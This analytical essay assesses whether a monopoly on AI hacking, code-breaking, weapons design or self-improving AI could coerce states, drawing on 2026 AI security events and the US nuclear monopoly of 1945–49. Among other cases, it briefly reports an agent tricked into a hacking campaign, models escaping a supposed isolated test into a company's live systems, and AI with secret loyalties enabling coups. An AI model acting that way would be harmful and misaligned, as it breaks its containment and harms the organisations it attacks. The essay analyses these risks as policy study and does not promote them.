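On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, Anthropic gave access to twelve partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain critical software. Because Anthropic chose the users, it had something close to exclusive control until others caught up.

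Mythos was much better at hacking than its predecessor. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, reports that Mythos turned a set of flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), while Anthropic's previous flagship model managed two. The Internet Governance Project reports that searching all of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen problems, one of them 27 years old. Such a search costs very little for a state, so Mythos came close to supplying zero-days on demand.

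Mythos came less close to letting its owner hurt anyone at will. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks, but had done so only against small, weakly defended networks. It was not known whether Mythos could beat a well-defended network with people watching for intruders. Schneier and Lie expected it to be least capable against software unlike what it had trained on, such as industrial controls, medical devices and the systems of regional banks, though they added that an attacker with expert knowledge of those fields might make up the difference. They also complained that Anthropic had not said how often Mythos reported flaws that did not exist. In April 2026, HARM was therefore plausible for a great many poorly protected organisations, but nobody had shown it for a major power's armed forces or banks.

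Others began to catch up almost immediately. Schneier and Lie report that by 17 April OpenAI had announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it also considered too dangerous for the general public. The security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. Some of what had seemed exclusive to Mythos was clearly available elsewhere, although finding a flaw is easier once a rival has announced that it exists.

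In July, a month after an American export directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had found an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Whoever was at fault, the incident is stronger evidence that a second company had models that could break into a real business through a previously unknown flaw.

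The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July as an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download and run. It scheduled the full weights for release by 27 July. On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski give the main results.

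| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full control of the attacked program, in 41 tasks based on recent browser flaws | 0 tasks | about 20 tasks |
| Average progress through a simulated company network of 32 steps | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 also scored 32 per cent on the full browser benchmark, which gives partial credit, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so ordinary customers would have got less from those models. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting the attacks. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on a single benchmark, and its one success in ten attempts could easily have been none or two. Still, Kimi K3, which no company can recall, got through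 the simulated network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

How long Anthropic's lead lasted depends on what counts as catching up:

| Measure | Date reached | Time after 7 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rival announces a model that it restricts for similar reasons | by 17 April | ten days at most |
| Outsiders reproduce many published examples with public models | by 17 April | ten days at most |
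| A rival's models enter a real company through an unknown flaw | disclosed in July | about three and a half months |
| An open-weight model completes the simulated network at least once | 23 July | about three and a half months |
| An open-weight model matches closed models at full browser exploits | not by 23 July | longer than three and a half months |

Anthropic had expected equivalent capabilities to spread within six to eighteen months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Rival laboratories developed them sooner, though the forecast may have been about right for open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in late August more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using such abilities. Days later OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and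 limited the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). By then at least two companies were deciding who could use such models, and neither could have stopped a customer or a government from turning to the other.

There is no public record of Anthropic or OpenAI threatening to attack anyone to get its way. The nearest known case of hostile use involved an earlier, ordinary product, Anthropic's coding agent. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked the agent into doing most of the work in a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations. The group stole information, but no one has reported that it demanded anything.

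Anthropic's clean record is weak evidence of how future holders of such a lead would behave. Its lead was short, its income depends on customers who trust it, and the American government could have shut it down or prosecuted its managers if it had tried blackmail. A state with the same lead would face fewer restraints. How quickly the lead shrank is better evidence, because it does not depend on anyone's good intentions. A monopoly of MacAskill's kind, if extended to hacking, would include a ban on rivals training such models, meant to keep the lead from shrinking. To preserve Anthropic's lead, the ban would have had to cover Moonshot in China as well as OpenAI.

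### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

Weaknesses in codes are harder to defend against than ordinary software flaws, because one mathematical weakness can affect every system that uses the same method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened any system in use. Later discoveries were more serious, and the companies kept them private.

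On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, called for an immediate upgrade of encryption. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that AI companies had privately told the agency of discoveries that put existing systems at risk. This was the first the public had heard of the discoveries. The NSA did not name the companies or the codes. The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to a summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

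In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries, though not the pause. They wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the mathematics itself and had always existed. They did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and they posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the chief technical officer of Britain's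 National Cyber Security Centre also called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report of 6 December, VandeHei (2026) added that Google had made similar progress, though less of it. None of the three companies had broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had agreed to pause, but *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites sources who said that all three had. According to one source, Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's research had almost stopped in November.

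The same sources said that the NSA was considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work in AI companies, and a right to see significant findings first. Together these measures would bring the United States closer to exclusive control of AI code-breaking, held by a spy agency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. Others doubted that it could do so. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, put one objection in the headline: "No way to maintain a monopoly over math". The American government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s.

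There is strong reason to doubt that control of code-breaking would stay exclusive. Two laboratories found weaknesses without help from each other, and a third was close to doing so. A government that locks up a model's weights still cannot stop a mathematician in another country from proving the same theorem. It can only hope to delay the discovery by guarding the methods and perhaps limiting access to computing power. The NSA's public warning suggests that it understood this. An agency that expected to be the only one able to read the world's messages for decades would have had good reason to keep quiet. By urging everyone to change their codes, the NSA gave up some of whatever advantage it had gained, presumably because it thought that American secrets would soon be at risk too.

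### Why broken codes are worth more in secret

A broken code is useful mainly while its users trust it. In 1917 British code-breakers read a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Before the American government published it, the British obtained a second copy in Mexico City, so that Germany would suspect a leak there and go on using its codes. If the holder of an exclusive code-breaking capability told a state "lift the tariff or we will read your messages", the state would change its codes and warn its allies.

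Suppose that reading a state's messages is worth 5 units a month to the holder, and that the state would keep using the code for two years if the holder's access stayed secret. The secret is then worth 120 units. If an open threat won a trade concession worth 10 units but led the state to replace the code at once, the holder would lose far more than it gained. The Cato Institute paper notes that destructive attacks can also spoil espionage that relies on staying inside a network for years, and gives this as one reason states use them sparingly.

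The same calculation gives a different answer when a code is about to go out of use. With one month left, the secret is worth only 5 units, so the holder gains more from the concession, which is worth 10. A rapid move to post-quantum cryptography reduces the holder's power but could make a threat more tempting in the last few weeks. The target could counter this simply by finishing the move a little early.

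Secretly reading messages can also strengthen threats unrelated to code-breaking. If a holder learns from a cabinet's private messages that the cabinet would give up 8 units to avoid a tariff but not 12, the holder can demand 8 and get it. The target may never know how the holder chose that amount. Valeriano and Jensen define cyber espionage partly as an effort to change the balance of information in a way that makes coercion possible. The coercive power still comes from the tariff, so this supports BREADTH only for a holder that already has other means of pressure.

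Old messages are a partial exception to the need for secrecy. Sabin reported an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read when they can. A state that changes its codes protects its future messages, but not the copies others have already made. A holder that could read those copies might find evidence of a minister's affair or a company's bribes, and could threaten to publish it without losing access to the rest of the archive. It could demand almost anything from the people concerned. The number of people it could coerce this way would depend on whose messages it had stored and how many of their secrets still mattered.

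## Exclusive control of weapons design and self-improving AI

A hacking tool is ready to use as soon as it works, but somebody still has to build and deliver a weapon after designing it. Weapons design alone therefore supports the critics' HARM and NO ESCAPE premises less than hacking does. Self-improving AI supports them more, since its holder could use it to improve both hacking and weapons design and to invent new capabilities.

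### From a design to a usable threat

A holder with a finished design still has five steps ahead of it.

| Step | What the holder has to do | Who might notice or intervene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Materials | obtain ingredients and equipment | suppliers, customs officers, firms that make DNA to order |
| Production | make enough of the weapon without an accident | inspectors, spies, staff who object |
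| Testing | find out whether it works outside a computer | satellites and sensors for large tests, only insiders for small ones |
| Delivery | get it to where it could hurt the target | the target's border police and armed forces |
| Demonstration | convince the target that it exists and works | everyone, since that is the purpose |

A project can fail at any of these. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and hurt nobody, because it had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. Two years later it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the sarin attack to argue that a similar group with AI could do far more harm, since AI could also guide it through finding materials and spreading the weapon. If this is right, exclusive control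 of weapons design would help with more of what the table lists than design alone, though it would not supply a factory.

Outsiders have the most control over materials. Hendrycks and colleagues note that states that secured uranium could regulate nuclear technology. Firms that make DNA can similarly refuse orders for known pathogens, but a pathogen that an AI has just invented may not match anything on their lists.

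If outsiders have an independent 25 per cent chance of discovering the work at each of the first four steps, the holder has about a 32 per cent chance (0.75^4) of reaching the demonstration unnoticed. Early discovery helps outsiders much more than late discovery, because the holder can't yet threaten them and they can still cut off its supplies or bomb the plant.

However, the holder of a narrow monopoly could justify buying cultures, building secure laboratories and testing samples more easily than Aum could, if its charter required it to prepare defences against new pathogens. Inspectors would find much the same equipment whether the aim was a vaccine or a weapon, so outsiders would depend on staff and member governments who knew the work's purpose to reveal it.

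The weapons that a small team could make in secret also tend to be poorly suited to coercion. A contagious pathogen needs no large factory, but nobody can aim it reliably or call it back. Drones are easy to aim and to use in small numbers, but they take factories, parts and time to make. Poisons are cheap and easy to aim, and may be enough to frighten a minister, but they don't spread, so they endanger the people in one building rather than a whole country.

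A holder could skip all five steps by threatening to publish a design and let others build the weapon. Publishing it would take almost no money or effort, but it would end the holder's exclusive control of that weapon and expose its own people to attack by whoever built it. The holder could also carry out the threat only once per design.

### Weapons that would also harm the holder

The potential for harm is easiest to believe in the case of a contagious pathogen. The Black Death killed about half of Europe's population without any human engineering, and Hendrycks et al. warn that because pathogens replicate, a small release could become a worldwide calamity. But a weapon that spreads this way is a poor tool for coercion. It would endanger the holder's own people, so few governments would expect the holder to use it over a tariff.

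Assurance is an even bigger problem. A state that gives in to an ordinary threat can hope to be spared, but a contagious pathogen may still reach it if the holder releases the pathogen against another target that refused. Complying therefore provides little safety, and the state has reason to refuse all but small demands. The holder also cannot release a little of the pathogen, wait for an answer and then stop, as it could with blackouts.

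Vaccinating its own people first would solve part of the holder's problem. Other states would find the threat easier to believe, and the holder could promise them the vaccine if they complied, which would restore their assurance that complying would keep them safe. This version is the most worrying because the holder would be the only supplier of the vaccine. The preparations would be hard to hide, though, because people would ask why a country was vaccinating millions against a disease that nobody had caught. Other states could also obtain and copy the vaccine, and the pathogen might mutate until the vaccine no longer worked.

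A pathogen that does not pass between people would not spread back to the holder either, but the holder would have to deliver it to every place it wanted to attack. Mirror bacteria are at the other extreme. These hypothetical organisms have reversed molecular structures and might evade the immune defences that normally stop infections. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that leading researchers have urged everyone to stop working towards them. A holder would have no obvious way to protect itself from mirror bacteria, so they would be of little use for winning a trade dispute.

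### A monopoly that can produce other capabilities

The critics' strongest point is that self-improving AI can be used to produce weapons and much else that a charter does not name. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". A charter might grant a monopoly on only hacking, weapons design and self-improving AI, but the holder could use self-improving AI to develop better sensors, chips, robots or propaganda. If nobody else may use AI to improve AI, this nominally narrow monopoly may, after a few years, give the holder the best version of almost everything AI can do.

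How soon this happens depends on how much AI speeds up research. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed.

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026) applies this reasoning to the leading AI companies, which have been within a few months of one another. Police and armies will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI. If one company pulls far enough ahead, only its systems may be good enough for the job, and people might have to rely on Anthropic's Claude, for example, to protect them from Claude. NO ESCAPE would then be true even for a target with plenty of money to spend on defence, because it would have to buy protection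 from the company it feared and would have trouble checking whether that protection worked against that company.

A defender could reply that the charter might let only the holder run automated AI research but require it to share the results. Cotra suggests a similar rule that would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. She would also require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and would have a third party check compliance with both requirements.

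The first rule fits badly with a narrow monopoly. A model good enough to do AI research could probably help outsiders build the next model or break into computers, which the founders wanted to prevent. The holder would therefore have to remove the dangerous abilities before sharing a model and keep the full version for itself. Outsiders would be better defended than if they got nothing, but they would still lack some of the holder's capabilities.

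### How much AI research AI can do

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of AI research, the ability to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. They gave 20 AI models eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. Models and experts directed the same coding agent, which did all the programming, and could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip.

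The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. A result that took a human expert 40 hours of computing would take the model about 17. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

Since December 2025 this efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, so models have mainly become quicker at reaching good results.

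Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas and found none with a major component that was new to the published literature. The human experts produced none either, so the result may reflect the short tasks as much as any limit of AI. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, since real research seldom comes with a clear score. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell by about half, but with so few tasks this could be chance.

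Their tasks did not include choosing which problems deserve study. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this in *TASTE*, where models chose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing.

The implications of these results depend heavily on whether the three-month doubling continues and carries over to research on thousands of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, the probability of a runaway acceleration driven by better research judgement alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

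For now, nobody has exclusive control of automated AI research. The models in the test came from several companies and were generally available. Anyone seeking a monopoly would have to take this ability away from people who already use it, or control only much stronger versions.

Drawing that line by the size of a training run, as MacAskill proposes, may be difficult. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the recent growth in what models can do has come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If algorithms keep improving, a run below any fixed limit will eventually produce a model that the founders meant to forbid. This would help rivals escape the monopoly unless the holder kept lowering the limit, which would widen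 the charter. But Kaplan also considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a holder that controlled most of the world's chips would keep a large advantage.

### Whether the lead would be decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how a lead in AI research could become a decisive strategic advantage. The leader would use its better AI to develop weapons and defences, then use or threaten to use them to end its rivals' AI programmes. The paper's list of these military capabilities draws partly on *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems*, from the research organisation RAND. It includes missile defences, coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and automated industry that could mass-produce all of these.

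Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two possible levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its opponents in any fight short of nuclear war, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat their nuclear forces. Subnuclear dominance would be enough to threaten most of the world, since only nine states have nuclear weapons, though many others rely on a nuclear ally. HARM and NO ESCAPE might then be true for most states but false for the most powerful ones.

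Moving to the second level would require a nearly perfect attack. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the holder has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one before it fires. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. The holder also could not rehearse the whole attack.

This calculation treats the ten submarines as independent of one another. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider it possible that a new kind of sensor could make the ocean transparent, which would reveal all ten at once. AI might also find mobile missile launchers or shoot down the missiles that survived, though they point out that the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s never produced a shield that could stop a Soviet attack.

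Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also think that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, by locating weapons or by helping drones knock out command centres. But they add that a state that feared for its missiles might keep them ready to fire at short notice and treat ambiguous signals as the start of an attack. It might do this even because of a rumour that the holder could find its submarines. Pressing such a state over trade would then be more dangerous for the holder, even if the rumour was false.

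Manufacturing could slow the holder down even if its designs were excellent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical work by Ding and Dafoe, who doubt that a general-purpose technology quickly leads to military dominance. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. An AI might design a better drone in a week, but if the factory takes two years to build, rivals have that long to notice and respond. Automated factories would shorten the delay, but someone would have to build the first ones with existing machines.

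Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how far ahead the leader has to be. They number AI systems by capability. A developer at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15, but it is much less clear that it could dominate rivals at level 29. Leaders often fail to keep a large lead because followers can copy them, for instance by training a model on a better model's answers.

This objection applies more strongly to a state that hopes to win an open race than to a legal monopoly, whose founders would forbid the rival at level 29 from training its model. If the ban worked, it would create the wide gap that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race is unlikely to produce.

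Theft is harder to forbid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five can stop the best-funded state spies. They expect reaching level four or five to take far more than a few months of quick fixes. A state that stole the holder's model could close most of the gap in a day if it had the chips and experts to use it. Such a theft would protect the strongest states from the holder, but a small country without chips or experts would gain nothing unless the thief chose to help it.

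### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals who cannot catch up may try to stop the leader instead. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for a situation in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI can expect the others to sabotage its project. They might secretly spoil its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation because large data centres are so easy to damage. To keep it stable, they recommend that states agree in advance how they would escalate, build their data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them.

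They use the same reasoning against a national project that seeks a monopoly. A compound in the American desert would be visible by satellite, and they doubt that China would wait for the United States to finish and then accept its orders. A project that included China would provoke less sabotage, but like any coalition, it would leave fewer powerful rivals outside to stop it.

The theory has only modest historical support. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had earlier proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place, and China and the Soviet Union both built large arsenals. A government that expects a rival to gain permanent control of the world has more reason to strike than the United States had, but striking would also risk a nuclear war that it could still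 hope to avoid by waiting.

Sabotage also has to come in time. From the air, a data centre that runs automated AI research looks the same as one that serves paying customers. If research were moving at ten times its old speed and rivals took six months to detect it and agree on a response, the holder would have made as much progress as once took five years. Rivals might not learn of the research until a new weapon appeared. Letting foreign inspectors in would shorten the delay, as long as they could see what the computers were working on.

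Even when it works, the threat of sabotage protects some states more than others. A great power can bomb a data centre, but a small state that tried would probably face a crushing response. Great powers would have a strong interest in stopping a holder close to ruling the world, but much less in stopping one extracting trade concessions from a distant island. The threat of sabotage is therefore better suited to preventing a decisive strategic advantage than to preventing the everyday coercion of weak states.

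### The odds that a very small group takes control

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay linked from Forethought's newsletter in November, tries to put numbers on the most extreme outcome. The writer gives a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Most of the risk comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders add up to about 8 per cent.

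The 23 per cent estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people who control them intend. A reader who thought there was a 70 per cent chance of both would count about 16 percentage points of risk from this source (0.7 × 23 = 16.1). The estimate combines the writer's direct guesses with a simple model based on more detailed guesses. The model can make the guesses consistent with one another but not accurate, and the ranges around the figures are wide.

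These estimates cover worlds with and without a narrow monopoly, so they do not give the odds that such a monopoly would acquire broad coercive power. They also concern control of the future, which is much harder to achieve than forcing a few dozen states to change their tax laws. And a small group could take control without threatening anyone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists exclusive access to powerful AI as one of three risk factors for a seizure of power, along with AI workers that are loyal only to an institution's leaders and AI systems with secret loyalties.

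The company figure is lower, according to nonplus, because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and stop it. MacAskill and Hadshar give much the same reason for rating a company least likely to become a world government. Cotra is less confident of this if AI progress becomes very fast, because a company might keep its best systems to itself and quickly develop weapons that threaten even the American military. If the government itself has exclusive control, or its leader is working with the company, only other states or rivals within the government could act as a check.

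## What nuclear monopoly and nuclear threats achieved

From July 1945 until August 1949 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. It used the bomb to destroy two cities, and it wanted a great deal from the Soviet Union. This period is the closest there is to a test of the critics' CREDIBILITY and BREADTH premises. The results mostly favour the defenders, but partly because the bomb was so hard to use, and a monopoly on hacking would be easier to use.

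### A monopoly with few bombs

In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for only seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history site, each bomb weighed over five tons and took a trained crew almost a day to put together. The site estimates that there were about 25 bombs in mid-1948 and 50 in mid-1949. Declassified government counts are at least twice as high, but for most of the period they were also below the minimum of 123 that air force planners requested in September 1945.

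Hardly anyone knew how small the stockpile was. Brien McMahon, the senator who had written most of the 1946 law on atomic energy, complained in a 1949 speech that the public could not tell whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Secrecy probably helped American diplomats, because a government with seven bombs benefits if its rival fears it has fifty. Soviet spies in the bomb project may have reduced that benefit.

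The monopoly's clearest success came in its first weeks. After bombing Hiroshima, President Truman warned Japan to expect more, and Japan surrendered nine days after the attack. Even in this case, the threat was not the only pressure on Japan, because in those nine days the United States also bombed Nagasaki and the Soviet Union entered the war.

### What Washington got from Moscow

The main dispute in 1945 was over Eastern Europe, where Washington wanted governments that the Soviet Union did not control. The historian Gar Alperovitz argued that the bomb made American diplomacy firmer and, for a time, made Moscow more willing to yield. In August, for instance, Bulgaria postponed an election that the Americans and British had objected to. But *Cold War Origins*, Gill's review of Alperovitz's book, points out that the concessions soon stopped. Talks in London broke down in September over Romania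 and Bulgaria, which were as firmly in the Soviet sphere as Greece was in the British one.

According to *Man of the Hour*, a biography of the scientist James Conant, US Secretary of State James Byrnes made his last attempt at atomic diplomacy at a conference in Moscow that December, after Soviet leaders had frustrated his efforts to use the monopoly as leverage for months. He came away with a promise that two opposition politicians would join each of the two governments, but Communists stayed in control of both.

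David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb project, thinks that Hiroshima made Stalin harder to deal with. Stalin wanted to show that the bomb did not frighten him, and he expected any concession to bring further demands. The Wilson Center's *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will* takes its title from a line in his correspondence with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In terms of the compliance condition, Stalin counted the later demands as part of what he would lose by giving in to the first.

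Alperovitz and Holloway agree that Washington hoped to gain from the bomb but differ over how Moscow reacted. Alperovitz's evidence of Soviet concessions covers only a few weeks, when Stalin had other reasons to be accommodating, such as hoping for American loans. Holloway's account fits the following four years better. Holloway also thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about starting a war, so it may have helped deter him even though it failed to compel him.

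The atomic bomb may have contributed to the Soviet withdrawal from Iran in 1946, but nobody has shown that it was needed. Soviet troops stayed in the north of the country past a March deadline for their departure, then left by May. Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Moscow was also under pressure at the United Nations, and Iran's prime minister had promised it a share in the country's northern oil. The Iranian parliament rejected the oil deal the next year, and Soviet troops did not return.

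In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin, even though the United States had the atomic bomb and it did not. The United States sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. This was the type that had bombed Japan, but none of the aircraft sent could carry an atomic bomb. The United States also supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. The nuclear monopoly did not prevent the blockade, and the airlift was the main reason the blockade failed. The bomb may still help explain why Soviet fighters did not shoot down the transport aircraft.

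### Why the monopoly won so little

A shortage of bombs cannot be the main reason the monopoly gave the United States so little leverage over the Soviet Union, because Soviet behaviour in Eastern Europe became harsher even as the American stockpile grew several times over between 1947 and 1949. When Communists took full power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, the United States had far more bombs than when Byrnes went to Moscow.

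The position of the Soviet army mattered more, because the army already occupied the countries in dispute. The United States, meanwhile, had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later. American bombers could have destroyed Soviet cities and still left Soviet troops in Romania. The Soviet army could also have responded to an American attack by invading America's allies in Western Europe.

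Stalin had reason to doubt that Truman would use the bomb over the composition of a Balkan government. The day after the Nagasaki bombing, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped further atomic attacks because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. There were also practical reasons for restraint. Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, notes that nuclear states have accepted enormous losses in conventional wars without using nuclear weapons, because these were more than their political aims required. Using nuclear weapons against a country that had none might also persuade other countries to build their own.

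Moscow also expected the monopoly to end soon. An Irish diplomatic report from late 1945, published by the Royal Irish Academy, relays an informant's claim that the Russians lacked only the method of assembling the bomb, hoped to have it within months, and therefore saw Western atomic policy as a "not very intelligent effort at 'power politics'". Their first test came almost four years later, but sooner than American intelligence expected, which in July 1949 still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. A target that expects to catch up has reason to refuse permanent concessions, even if it is wrong about the date.

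### The record of later threats

One country's experience over four years could be unrepresentative, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many disputes. Two studies from 2013 seem to conflict. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, found no advantage for nuclear states, and they developed the argument in a chapter of their later book, *Standoffs*. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* found that having more warheads than one's opponent does help.

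| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they count | threats of force that demand a change | crises between two nuclear-armed states |
| Size | 210 threats, or 242 pairs of challenger and target, 1918–2001 | 26 pairings from 20 crises, each entered once for each side, making 52 |
| What counts as success | the target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force | the state wins the crisis, and a compromise does not count |
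| Main comparison | challengers with and without nuclear weapons | sides with more and fewer warheads |
| Result | 20 per cent success with nuclear weapons, 32 per cent without | the side with more warheads is more likely to win |

Sechser and Fuhrmann's data are the better comparison for a narrow AI monopoly, because most of the targets had no nuclear weapons. When only the challenger had them, its threats succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for all other threats. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, they estimated success rates of 29 per cent for nuclear challengers and 41 per cent for others. That difference could be due to chance, so the data show no visible advantage from nuclear weapons but do not show that they make threats less effective. The result was similar when they counted warheads, treated partial compliance as success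 or left out the years before 1945.

Many of the failures involved demands that the target could have met without giving up much. North Korea refused under threat to release the crew of the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Iran kept its American hostages in 1979. South Africa, which had its own small nuclear arsenal by the 1980s, could not frighten its neighbours into ending their support for the African National Congress. These cases count against BREADTH more clearly than the failures over Eastern Europe, where Moscow had much more to lose.

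Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that threats work best when the state making them could seize what it wants anyway, or could carry them out with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they cannot free a hostage or capture a town intact, and a state that used one over such a dispute would face sanctions, isolation and new enemies.

Kroenig starts from brinkmanship, in which each side keeps raising the risk of a nuclear war, which neither wants, until one gives way. Suppose winning is worth 10 units to each side, and a nuclear war would do 100 units of harm to the side with more warheads and 200 to the other. The side with more warheads can accept up to a 10 per cent risk of war (10/100) and the other only 5 per cent (10/200), so the other should give way first. A state could therefore gain from nuclear superiority even if it would never deliberately start a nuclear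 war.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) replied to Kroenig in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that entering each pairing twice makes the evidence look larger than it is, because an American victory is the same event as a Soviet defeat. They also criticised his treatment of allies in the 1961 Berlin crisis, which the United States, by their reading, lost despite having more warheads than the Soviet Union. Kroenig compared the Soviet Union separately with Britain and France, in addition to the United States, as if the American arsenal did not protect them. This turned a case against his theory into four observations in its favour.

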